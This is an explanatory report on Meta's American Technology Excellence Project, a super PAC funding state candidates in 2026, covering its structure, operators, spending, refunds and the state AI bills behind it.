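# American Technology Excellence Project: Meta's super PAC for state elections

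## What the group is, who runs it and what it says it wants

The American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP) is a political committee through which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, spends money on state elections in the United States. Meta launched it on 23 September 2025, put $45 million into it and said it would back candidates of either party who favour AI development. ATEP works outside California, where Meta has a separate committee, and it campaigns largely through two other groups, one for Republicans and one for Democrats. In July and August 2026, as the midterm elections approached, it returned $22 million to Meta, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which cites the New York Times.

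### How a company may pay for state campaigns

Meta and the press call ATEP a super PAC. A PAC, or political action committee, collects money to spend on elections. An ordinary PAC can give some of that money to candidates, but a super PAC cannot. A super PAC may, however, take unlimited sums from companies, associations and individuals and spend as much as it likes for or against a candidate, as CIO Dive explained when ATEP launched. It must not coordinate that spending with any campaign. An advertisement or mailing that a group pays for without such coordination is called an independent expenditure.

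ATEP is a section 527 organisation, a type of US tax-exempt group whose main purpose is to influence elections. The Federal Election Commission oversees federal PACs but not groups that stay out of federal races. Such a group registers with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on one form and reports its donors and spending on another. It can skip the second form if it works only on state or local races and regularly files public reports with a state. These rules come from the notes to *California*, a page in ProPublica's database of IRS filings. Reports are due monthly or quarterly in an election year but can be half-yearly in other years, so money that arrives in September of an odd-numbered year may not be made public until winter.

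Federal law forbids corporations to give money to federal candidates. Meta acknowledges the ban in its published policy on political engagement, and since 2011 it has had a separate, federally registered committee, Meta PAC, for employees who want to support such candidates. Some states allow companies to give to candidates for governor or the legislature, and others do not. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies have been free to pay for their own advocacy, independently of candidates, in both federal and state races.

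The location of the bills explains why Meta went to the states better than the federal ban does, since Meta could have set up a federal super PAC instead. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* said Congress looked unlikely to pass significant technology rules soon, while bills often get through statehouses far more easily.

### The launch and the three aims

Meta gave its announcement to Axios first. Its spokesperson, Rachel Holland, said the company was investing "tens of millions" in the project, but could not yet say which states it would start with or how many people it would employ. ATEP's end-of-year report to the IRS, as recorded by ProPublica, lists $45 million received on 24 September, the day after the launch. In early February 2026, Politico reported that Meta had put a total of $65 million into ATEP and its California counterpart, as excerpted in AllSides' *Meta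 drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026).

The main reason, according to Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, was a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened American innovation and investment in AI. "Patchwork" is the industry's usual word for state AI laws that differ from one another. Holland added that poorly drafted state proposals, of which the company counted 1,100 that year, could set the United States back in the AI race with China.

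Outside observers read the launch more as self-defence than as a complaint about inconsistent state laws. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Meta lists among the groups it works with, told CIO Dive that state laws were becoming a real threat to AI companies. Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, found the intensity of the industry's resistance "a bit surprising" because the proposed rules were not stringent. Hansen guessed that companies expected much bigger demands later and were preparing for them. That would explain, as the patchwork argument does not, why a company would want friendly legislators in office for years and not just the defeat of particular bills.

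The launch statement set out three aims that candidates of either party should share:

- promoting and defending US technology companies and American leadership in technology
- advocating for AI progress
- putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI.

None of these is a position on a bill. Meta's policy on political engagement is somewhat more concrete. On AI, Meta asks for "pro-innovation" and "smart" regulation, so it doesn't oppose all rules, but it doesn't name any it would accept. On children, it wants laws that would make app stores verify a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child can download an app. So for Meta, "putting parents in charge" means a specific kind of law, one that places the duty on whoever runs the app store. Judging whether Meta is sincere about this aim would require looking at its conduct, not just a launch statement. In the policy,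 Meta also complains of a "patchwork" of child-safety laws, as Rice did of AI laws.

The tax registrations are much less specific. Both of ATEP's partisan arms give their purpose in the same words: "Support or oppose the election of state and local candidates." There is no mention of AI, technology companies, parents or party. Rice talked about supporting state candidates, but the registered purpose also covers local races and campaigns against candidates. A lawyer would write something this broad for almost any group that wants to keep its options open, so the wording isn't evidence of a hidden plan. It does mean that Meta could drop any of the three aims and both arms would still be operating within their declared purpose.

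### Baker and Hilltop

Meta put ATEP in the hands of two outside operators, the Republican strategist Brian Baker and the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions.

Baker has worked for large conservative donors. A profile by the Center for Public Integrity lists Baker as president of Ending Spending Action Fund, a conservative super PAC that J. Joe Ricketts, the founder of the brokerage TD Ameritrade, set up in 2010. Baker earlier advised the Republican senators Bob Dole and Richard Shelby. The Ricketts family also founded a related nonprofit, Ending Spending, Inc. CREW's *Dark money group Ending Spending spent nearly $3 million in 2017* cites a tax return showing that the nonprofit paid Baker $2.895 million that year, up from $430,886 the year before, although its income had dropped from $11.1 million to $1 million.

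Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republicans, who had accused the company of bias against conservatives. Business Insider and Quartz both take this from the New York Times. Baker's connection to Zuckerberg may be older, as a 2022 press article credits Baker with giving "a boost" to Zuckerberg's donations for election infrastructure. The article, which the technology trade group NetChoice reproduced on its site, doesn't explain what the boost was. At ATEP's launch, Baker called for state legislators who would champion the country's technological future, "not cede it to global adversaries".

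Hilltop has comparable Democratic credentials. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, lists Barack Obama's campaigns, Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and the Service Employees International Union among the firm's clients. Among its partners, Patrick Dillon was deputy director of political affairs in the Obama White House, according to Georgetown University's *Patrick Dillon (COL ’99)*, and Courtni Pugh was senior adviser for California to Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, according to APAICS's *Courtni Pugh*. The firm has also long worked for business. The biography of its founder, Nick Baldick, in LittleSis' *Nicholas Baldick* lists teachers' and service workers' unions alongside state and local campaigns for Fortune 100 companies, including a bank, a hospital operator and an airline. A large company seeking help in Democratic statehouse races would be an ordinary client for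 Hilltop.

Meta announced that Baker and Hilltop would run ATEP jointly, two months before either of its arms started reporting. Baker may well handle the Republican arm and Hilltop the Democratic one, but the announcement didn't divide the work that way. Khaki Brownlow is treasurer of the Republican arm, Forge the Future Project. Nhi Pham is treasurer of the Democratic arm, Making Our Tomorrow, and Peter Kauffman is its spokesman. It isn't clear from their titles who picks the races. In Texas, Forge the Future Project bought nearly all its advertising, mail and phone outreach through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia consulting firm.

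### Four committees, one funder

Meta's state operation grew from two committees to four within months. In an earlier version of its political engagement policy, Meta wrote that it "plans to support" state candidates through two "newly formed" organisations, ATEP and the California committee. In a later version, which includes filings up to the middle of 2026, it reported supporting candidates through four. The figures below for the two arms are from ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*.

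| Committee | Whom it backs | Start | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| META California | California candidates of either party | August 2025 | $20 million |
| American Technology Excellence Project | State candidates of either party outside California | September 2025 | $45 million |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats in state races | First report begins 18 November 2025 | $2.75 million, January to March 2026 |
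| Forge the Future Project | Republicans in state races | First report begins 20 November 2025 | $2.75 million, January to March 2026 |

The last two rows were not meant to add to the money in the first two, because Meta funds ATEP and ATEP was to fund the arms. An arrangement like this is useful in primaries, where a Republican candidate gains little from the help of a group that is also spending on Democrats.

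Waltens, in *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries*, found that a committee called "Forge the Future Project with Meta" reported receiving $1.365 million from Meta itself in February 2026. Taken literally, this would mean Meta paid its Republican arm directly rather than through ATEP.

The IRS data instead suggest, though not conclusively, that ATEP supplied everything the two arms received. The arms took in a combined $5.5 million in the first quarter of 2026. For the same filings, ProPublica lists $6 million in contributions from ATEP to other organisations, rounded to the nearest million, including two payments of about $2 million each on 17 February. If Meta had covered $1.365 million of Forge the Future Project's income, ATEP's share for both arms would be only $4.1 million, and the rest of its contributions would have to have gone to some other recipient.

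Forge the Future Project told the IRS that it spent $1.36 million in the quarter, almost exactly what the Texas committee took in. The Texas and federal filings probably describe the same money, with the Texas report naming Meta as the original source. Meta may instead have funded a separate Texas account directly, since a committee that reports to a state may never appear in the IRS data. The California committee seems to be missing from that data, because ProPublica's $46 million total for Meta's contributions is too small to include the $20 million for California. Meta paid in either case. The route matters mainly for calculating totals, since adding the arms' income to ATEP's $45 million would count some dollars twice.

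Before ATEP, Meta launched META California, short for Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, in August 2025. It had the same three aims that ATEP announced a month later. A Meta spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* that "Sacramento’s regulatory environment" could stifle innovation and put the state's lead in technology at risk. Governor Gavin Newsom's office disagreed, saying that California had not become a centre of innovation by turning its back on new technology.

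The California acronym serves a legal purpose, because the state requires a committee with a sponsor to include the sponsor's name in its own. Texas has a similar rule for a company that establishes or controls a committee, which is why the Republican arm is "Forge the Future Project" in its IRS registration but adds "with Meta" in Texas. No such rule applies to the IRS registration, and the name "American Technology Excellence Project" does not mention Meta. A voter who looks up the sender of a leaflet could therefore learn who paid from the name alone in Texas or California, but in a state without a comparable rule might have to find the registration, where both arms list Meta Platforms, Inc. as a related organisation.

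Super PACs rarely have a single corporate owner. Other technology money in the 2026 elections came from several donors at once, such as the $100 million that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in August 2025. Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg Gets a Personal Political Piggy Bank With Meta Super PAC* quotes a passage from The Verge in which campaign finance experts said they knew of hardly any company that had created its own super PAC, least of all one under a single person's control. Zuckerberg has that control through Meta's share structure. The article was about the California committee, but the point also applies to ATEP because Meta funds both.

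Meta's policy says that the head of global policy oversees all political activity, that a board committee of independent directors oversees the policy on contributions, and that executives' personal political preferences have no influence. The first two claims describe procedure, and a company would be taking a foolish risk by inventing them. The third is harder to believe fully, because outsiders cannot check it and one of the two operatives running ATEP is the strategist Zuckerberg hired to repair relations with Republicans.

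It is similarly difficult to establish how the committees choose candidates. Officers sign IRS forms under penalty of perjury, so the forms are good evidence of who paid, who is connected to whom and what purpose a group has declared, but they don't record the reasons for an endorsement. For federal candidates, Meta publishes a list of considerations that includes the company's presence in a district, political balance and whether the candidate could work on issues relevant to Meta. For the four state organisations, the policy gives only one criterion, that candidates be "aligned with Meta's policy priorities". In April 2026, after Meta had spent $1.3 million on the Texas primaries, *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026) reported the company's explanation that it wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Meta also pointed to the statement Rice had made at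 the launch.

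## Where the money went and how the candidates did

By the end of March 2026, ATEP's two arms had spent about $2.05 million, less than a twentieth of what Meta had put into ATEP six months earlier. Forge the Future Project spent about two-thirds of that, and Making Our Tomorrow spent the other $694,332, according to IRS reports collected by ProPublica. Documented spending on named candidates is limited to Texas, Illinois and California, where Meta's separate committee operates.

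| State | Candidate | Office | Spent in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Kelly Hancock (R) | Comptroller | about $495,000 | Lost the primary |
| Texas | Trent Ashby (R) | State Senate | about $194,000 | — |
| Texas | David Cook (R) | State Senate | about $174,000 | — |
| Texas | Brett Ligon (R) | State Senate | about $152,000 | Won a special election in May; November rematch — |
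| Texas | Cole Hefner (R), Cody Harris (R) | State House | nearly $38,000 each | — |
| Texas | Morgan Meyer (R) | State House | about $29,000 | — |
| Texas | Helen Kerwin (R), Pat Curry (R) | State House | $27,000 to $30,000 each | — |
| Texas | Caroline Harris Davila (R) | State House | about $23,000 | — |
| Texas | Lacey Hull (R) | State House | about $21,000 | — |
| Texas | Janie Lopez (R) | State House | just under $9,000 | — |
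| Illinois | Paul Kendrick (D) | State House, 12th district | about $142,000 | Won the primary; November — |
| Illinois | Adam Braun (D) | State House, 13th district | about $106,000 | Lost the primary |
| Illinois | Aja Kearney (D) | State House, 34th district | about $49,000 | Lost the primary |
| Illinois | Jaime Andrade (D) | State House, 40th district | about $43,000 | Lost the primary |
| California | Xavier Becerra (D) | Governor | about $1.2 million | Reached the general election; November — |

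A dash marks an unconfirmed result. The Texas sums run to late February, and the Illinois sums cover only the first $340,000 of advertising.

### Texas

Forge the Future Project backed twelve Texas Republicans before the primary on 3 March. According to figures Waltens took from campaign finance reports, Hancock got nearly 40% of the money, the three state Senate candidates got a total of about $520,000, and the eight House members, all incumbents, got a total of about $215,000.

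So the largest share went to a candidate for comptroller, an office with no vote on AI bills. However, the comptroller collects the state's taxes, and Meta owns AI data centre campuses in Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Taxes may explain the choice, but Meta has not given its reasons.

Voters would have learned little about AI from the campaign. Hancock's ad focused on low taxes and better education and left out AI and data centres, according to a Houston Chronicle article excerpted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The first digital ads appeared on 20 February, only eleven days before the vote.

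Ligon did better, winning a special election on 2 May for a Senate seat that Brandon Creighton had given up to run a university system. His only opponent was a Democrat, Ron Angeletti. According to *Republican Brett Ligon, former Montgomery County DA, wins special election* (Serrano and DeGuzman, 2026), the win gave Ligon the seat only until January, and the two men were to meet again in November for a full term.

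The November election changed the value of these investments, regardless of who won the individual races. Democrats took control of the Texas House for the first time in more than two decades (Downey, 2026, *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*). They also won every statewide office and had flipped 22 House seats by the next morning (Montoya Coggins, 2026, *A Flip In The Texas House*). Republicans kept the state Senate, according to the Associated Press's calls (Evans, 2026, *Texas election results*).

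Any of the eight House incumbents Meta backed who kept their seats will therefore be in the minority. Meta had built an operation that could back both parties, but all of its documented spending in Texas went to Republicans. It has more to gain in the Senate, where the candidates it backed would be in the majority if they won.

### Illinois

In Illinois, Meta worked through Making Our Tomorrow, a committee that registered with the state in February 2026. Its chair was Brian Rice, the Meta vice president who had explained ATEP's purpose at its launch. Meta gave the committee $750,000 on 12 February. The committee's Illinois filings show that it paid $561,032 to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions, between 18 February and 9 March. They list Meta as the only donor and don't mention ATEP.

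The sums per candidate come from an early count in Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*. About $221,000 of the later spending isn't broken down by candidate, which is enough to change the order of the four candidates.

Only Kendrick won. He had worked in the Obama White House and on Governor JB Pritzker's campaign. With about 90% of ballots counted, he led his nearest rival by 48% to 23%, according to The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*. Kearney lost 59% to 41% to Cleopatra Cowley, a campaigner against gun violence whose daughter was shot dead in 2013. Braun finished third or lower in a race won by Demi Palecek, a National Guard member who had said she would refuse orders if the Guard were deployed to Illinois.

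Andrade's defeat was the most surprising, because he had held his seat since 2013. Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, a community organiser, beat him by 55.7% to 44.3%, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026).

Even if all four candidates had won, Meta might not have gained four reliable votes. Rallies noted that several of the candidates Meta helped had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centres. Meta may have preferred them to their opponents anyway, or wanted goodwill from likely winners.

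### California and the search for other states

META California spent about $1.2 million to support Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to the New York Times report that Anastasakos summarised. That is about as much as Forge the Future Project had spent on all twelve Texans by late February. Meta also gave $5 million to California Leads, a political group that does not focus on AI. If that gift was in addition to the $65 million for Meta's own committees, Meta committed about $70 million to state politics.

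It is less clear whether Meta spent on candidates in other states. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed Meta spending only in Texas and Illinois as of June 2026 and described META California as dormant. The tracker either missed the Becerra money or predates it, so a state's absence from the list is weak evidence that Meta spent nothing there. Anastasakos wrote that Meta's committees were active in primaries "particularly in states weighing data center moratoriums or AI legislation", which could describe more than three states.

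### The refunds

ATEP returned $22 million to Meta in two payments in July and August 2026, and META California returned $3 million in August. The New York Times reported the refunds on 16 October. After the refunds, Meta's net contributions were $23 million to ATEP (45 − 22) and $17 million to META California (20 − 3), for a total of $40 million, down from $65 million.

IRS reports trace only $2.05 million of the $23 million to the two arms' own spending, all of it by the end of March. The other $21 million or so covers anything the committees spent after March, their running costs and any cash they still had, so the $23 million is not a measure of ATEP's election spending. At the end of March, the arms alone held about $3.4 million that they had received but not spent.

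Meta's spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" but would not say why they happened, so any explanation is an inference.

The simplest explanation is that ATEP had more money than it could use. State legislative races are cheap. ATEP's arms had spent $2 million by the end of March, and it would have struggled to spend the other $43 million by November.

Public hostility to AI is another possible reason, since a candidate in a close race might not want Meta's help. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, said AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He was talking to Sledge about the industry's congressional super PACs, but Meta owns data centres and had at least as much reason to worry.

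Poor results could also have played a part. By July Meta knew that Hancock and three of its four Illinois candidates had lost. But Meta could have backed other candidates instead, and the $22 million it took back was far more than the roughly $700,000 spent on the losing ones.

The surplus theory fits the figures best, but it doesn't explain why Meta wanted the money back before the election instead of leaving it in ATEP for the next one. Other donors were also pulling back. Anastasakos reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's super PAC networks.

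### Leading the Future and Public First

Two other networks spent much more visibly than Meta. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Like Meta, each has one group for Democrats and one for Republicans, but both networks concentrate on Congress.

| | ATEP | Leading the Future | Public First |
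|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Meta | Greg and Anna Brockman; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic; some donors undisclosed |
| Money | $45 million, of which $22 million went back | $125 million | At least $40 million, from Anthropic |
| Main target | State offices | Congress | Congress |
| November 2026 | Democrats took the Texas House, where it had backed Republicans | Lost its biggest competitive race | Most of its Republicans in close races lost |

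The funding figures for the two congressional networks come from Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Public First's donors are the hardest to identify, because the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, doesn't have to disclose them. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor.

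*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money it gave on elections. Yet by Koltai's count, the nonprofit has passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. Either other donors supplied that money or the condition covers only some of Anthropic's gifts. ATEP's funding is more transparent, since all its known money comes from Meta, which announced that it was the source.

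The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

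All of Meta's reported spending in Texas, Illinois and California supported candidates, although the arms' registered purpose also allows them to oppose candidates. Meta's documented spending includes nothing like the campaign against Bores, which makes its effort gentler and probably less frightening to a legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill.

Both congressional networks avoided risk before November. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's arms spent on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

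Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republicans it backed did hardly better than the industry's. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Party probably mattered more than either network's position on AI, since Democrats did so well that year.

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while its Republican arm promoted a Texan as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also treated Trump differently depending on the audience. Hancock's ad on taxes and education was thus typical of the ads that AI money bought in 2026. Such ads make sense if the aim is to elect a friendly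 politician, but a win then provides almost no evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

### What the totals leave out

Most published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections exclude Meta's state spending. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026) quotes the tracker's August figures of $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent, which were also for federal races. ATEP and its arms don't report to the Federal Election Commission, so counts based on federal filings miss them.

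Anyone who wants Meta's total has to combine IRS reports with overlapping state filings that cover different periods. In Illinois, for example, the state filings show that Making Our Tomorrow had spent $561,032 by 9 March, while the IRS figure for the whole quarter is $133,300 higher. The difference could be last-minute advertising before the 17 March primary, administrative costs or spending in another state.

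### Why wins and losses are a poor measure

Even a complete tally of winners would be a poor measure of the effect of Meta's money, because Meta gave to many candidates who were likely to win anyway. The eight Texas House members were incumbents, who normally start with an advantage. The $142,000 of advertising is unlikely to have produced Kendrick's 25-point lead on its own, though it may have added to it.

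Losses are equally ambiguous. Andrade may have received help because he was in trouble, in which case his defeat is weak evidence of whether the ads worked. Another incumbent lost the same night in a race where Meta's committee had no candidate. The Illinoize's *Hammond, Andrade Lose Primaries* reported that Norine Hammond, the second-ranking Republican in the state House, lost in western Illinois to a challenger from her party's right.

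A researcher estimating the effect of Meta's support would need to compare these candidates with similar ones Meta didn't support, and to account for what other donors spent on both sides. The seventeen candidates, spread across three states and chosen by Meta for reasons it hasn't disclosed, are too few and too different from one another for that. The results show only that Meta's support didn't guarantee victory, since at least four of the candidates lost.

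Meta's money could also have had an effect without changing any election result. A legislator who knows the company has $45 million for state races may become more cautious about a bill, even in a state where Meta never buys an ad. Evidence of that would have to come from the bills and how legislators handled them.

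## The state bills at issue and the push for one federal rule

When Meta launched ATEP, it cited the 1,100 proposals that states had introduced in 2025 but did not name a bill it wanted to stop. The strength of its complaint depends on what those bills would have done and which of them Meta opposed.

### What the 1,100 bills were

In their launch coverage, Axios described Meta's figure as a count of technology policy proposals, while CIO Dive, citing a written statement from Meta, described it as a count of AI-related bills. CIO Dive's version is probably right, because independent counts of AI bills were close to 1,100. Neither outlet reported where Meta got the number.

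MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, had counted 1,136 AI-related bills by late November, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* puts the final count for the year at 1,208. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 1,033, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025). An NCSL official said about 100 had become law, PYMNTS reported.

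Meta didn't inflate the number, but MultiState's count includes many bills that no AI company would mind, such as those that set up study committees, fund AI education or offer incentives for AI investment. MultiState also counts many New York proposals twice, because legislators there often introduce the same bill in both chambers.

Narrower counts are far smaller. *The State of State AI* (2025), a report by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and counts 210. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' tracker, cited in Consumer Federation of America (2025), covers only general rules for private organisations.

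| Who counted | What they counted | Introduced in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL | Anything related to AI | 1,033 | about 100 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | 210 | 20, some still awaiting a signature |
| International Association of Privacy Professionals | General rules for private organisations only | 56 by July | 6 |

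Of the 144 laws on MultiState's list, 67 dealt with deepfakes, and only 28, equal to about 2% of the bills introduced, placed specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already disputed the "1,000+" figure in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* before ATEP existed. Adler judged that about 40% of the bills weren't really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. Adler estimated that no more than 40 or so proposals a year matter for the development of the most advanced models. More proposals probably matter to Meta, since it also runs social networks and chatbots.

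### Which bills Meta fought

Meta's clearest opposition was to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to follow safety rules meant to prevent catastrophes and to undergo independent audits. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta vice president Rob Sherman sent the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, a five-page letter setting out "significant concerns". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

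Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53, requires much less. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not punish employees who raise alarms. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions lawmakers made to opponents, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, six days after ATEP's launch.

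Accounts of Meta's position on SB 53 conflict. A Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, citing other media reports, listed Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents".

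The Assembly committee's summary of opponents lists only trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. While several technology bills were on Newsom's desk, Meta's spokesperson wouldn't comment on whether the company opposed any of them, according to ArcaMax. Government Technology didn't cite a letter from Meta like the one on SB 1047, so the better-supported reading is that Meta could tolerate SB 53. But praising a law after the governor has signed it carries little risk, so Meta's praise doesn't show that it wanted the law.

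California's legislature also passed two bills that September on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. SB 243 requires operators to make clear that the chatbot isn't human and to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. For minors, operators must also include break reminders every three hours and measures to prevent sexual content. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025) would have gone further by banning operators from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions.

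Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, arguing that the latter's broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. The outcome largely favoured the technology groups that had lobbied on the bills, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

Meta probably opposed AB 1064, but the evidence is indirect. The Daily Journal found that Meta spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and listed AB 1064 among the bills it lobbied on. ArcaMax's figures put only $219,800 of that in the first half of the year. Lobbying disclosures don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to fight her. The opponents named in the California Senate Judiciary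 Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* are again industry associations. Meta's position on SB 243 is unclear.

Meta's position on New York's RAISE Act, which became law at the end of 2025 after last-minute negotiations, is equally unclear. Like SB 53, the act requires developers of the most advanced models to have a safety plan and report serious incidents. Leading the Future ran the campaign against the act's co-author, Alex Bores, so that campaign is not evidence of Meta's view.

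The news site Rallies linked Meta's spending in the Illinois primaries to an approaching vote on a social media tax in the state. Proposals on data centre incentives and on the algorithms platforms use for minors were also at issue there. All three would affect Meta's business, the tax more directly than most AI safety rules would, but Meta's position on them is unclear.

ATEP had little to do with the industry's main successes on these bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before ATEP existed. He vetoed AB 1064 three weeks after ATEP launched, but four months before the first known ads from its arms. Lobbying is the simpler explanation. Meta's California committee already existed when legislators narrowed AB 1064 in early September, so its money may have had some influence, but they still passed the bill.

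### Data centres in Texas

Texas is a poor example of the patchwork of state AI laws that Meta cited to explain its spending there. The state's main AI law, enacted in 2025, bans uses such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against protected groups. Lawmakers removed many of the bill's duties on private companies before passing it, according to MultiState.

The more pressing dispute in Texas is over the construction of data centres. Some opponents want moratoriums, or temporary bans on new construction. The Texas Tribune reported that state and local officials have clashed over whether to regulate data centres at all, amid worries about the state's water supply. A moratorium could stop Meta from expanding its campuses there, even if the state regulated AI lightly.

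The patchwork argument hardly applies to data centres, because each one has to follow only the rules of the place where it is built, while an AI model has users in every state. Meta's interest in Texas is therefore partly that of any large builder that needs land, power and water.

The legislature will take up data centres in 2027. House Speaker Dustin Burrows and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, had both made the issue a priority. After the Democratic victories in November, both chambers will probably have new leaders by then.

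### The patchwork argument, step by step

Meta and its allies argue roughly as follows:

1. States' AI rules differ from one another.
2. Complying with all of them is costly.
3. The cost slows American companies in their race with China.
4. States should therefore hold back.

State rules differ, but they aren't necessarily incompatible. SB 53 allows 15 days to report most incidents and the RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it, allows 72 hours, so a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The Future of Privacy Forum found that states also define terms such as "chatbot" and "frontier model" differently, which affects who has to comply. However, six of the seven main chatbot bills in its study required the same basic notice that the user is not talking to a human. Adler asked critics of state laws to point to actual contradictions instead of citing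 the number of bills.

Many have warned that state AI laws will be costly to follow, but there is little data on the actual costs. In *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Jenner & Block expected "uneven compliance burdens". Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said SB 53 could lead to 50 sets of rules that startups couldn't afford to follow. Yet SB 53 applies to almost no startups, because few of them train models on the scale it covers, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that it would formalise what many leading developers already do. Meta can absorb fixed legal costs far more easily than a small competitor.

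Colorado is a better example for the industry. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, then delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that mainly requires notice. Lawmakers may have been responding to lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department as well as to the law's cost. They made the change before any court ruled and without action by Congress.

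The claim about China has the least support. The closest thing to evidence is a letter in which three trade groups complained that SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. An American company could then have duties that a Chinese competitor does not. But publishing a safety plan takes little work compared with training a model with 10^26 operations, and the groups were objecting to the law's narrow coverage. Limits on data centres could plausibly slow American companies more, but the delay would come from the limits themselves rather than from differences between states.

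The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the first three steps were right, because a strict federal law would remove the differences between state laws just as well as a weak one, and so would other states copying California. States have also acted because Congress hasn't. The Texas Tribune reported in the spring of 2026 that hundreds of AI bills had stalled in the current Congress. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". If the states had held back, no law like SB 53 would have existed anywhere in the country.

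### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, would make most of this argument unnecessary. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a large budget package. Senator Ted Cruz pushed for limits on state laws in the Senate's version, but senators removed them before the package became law in July. Meta launched its California committee in August and ATEP in September.

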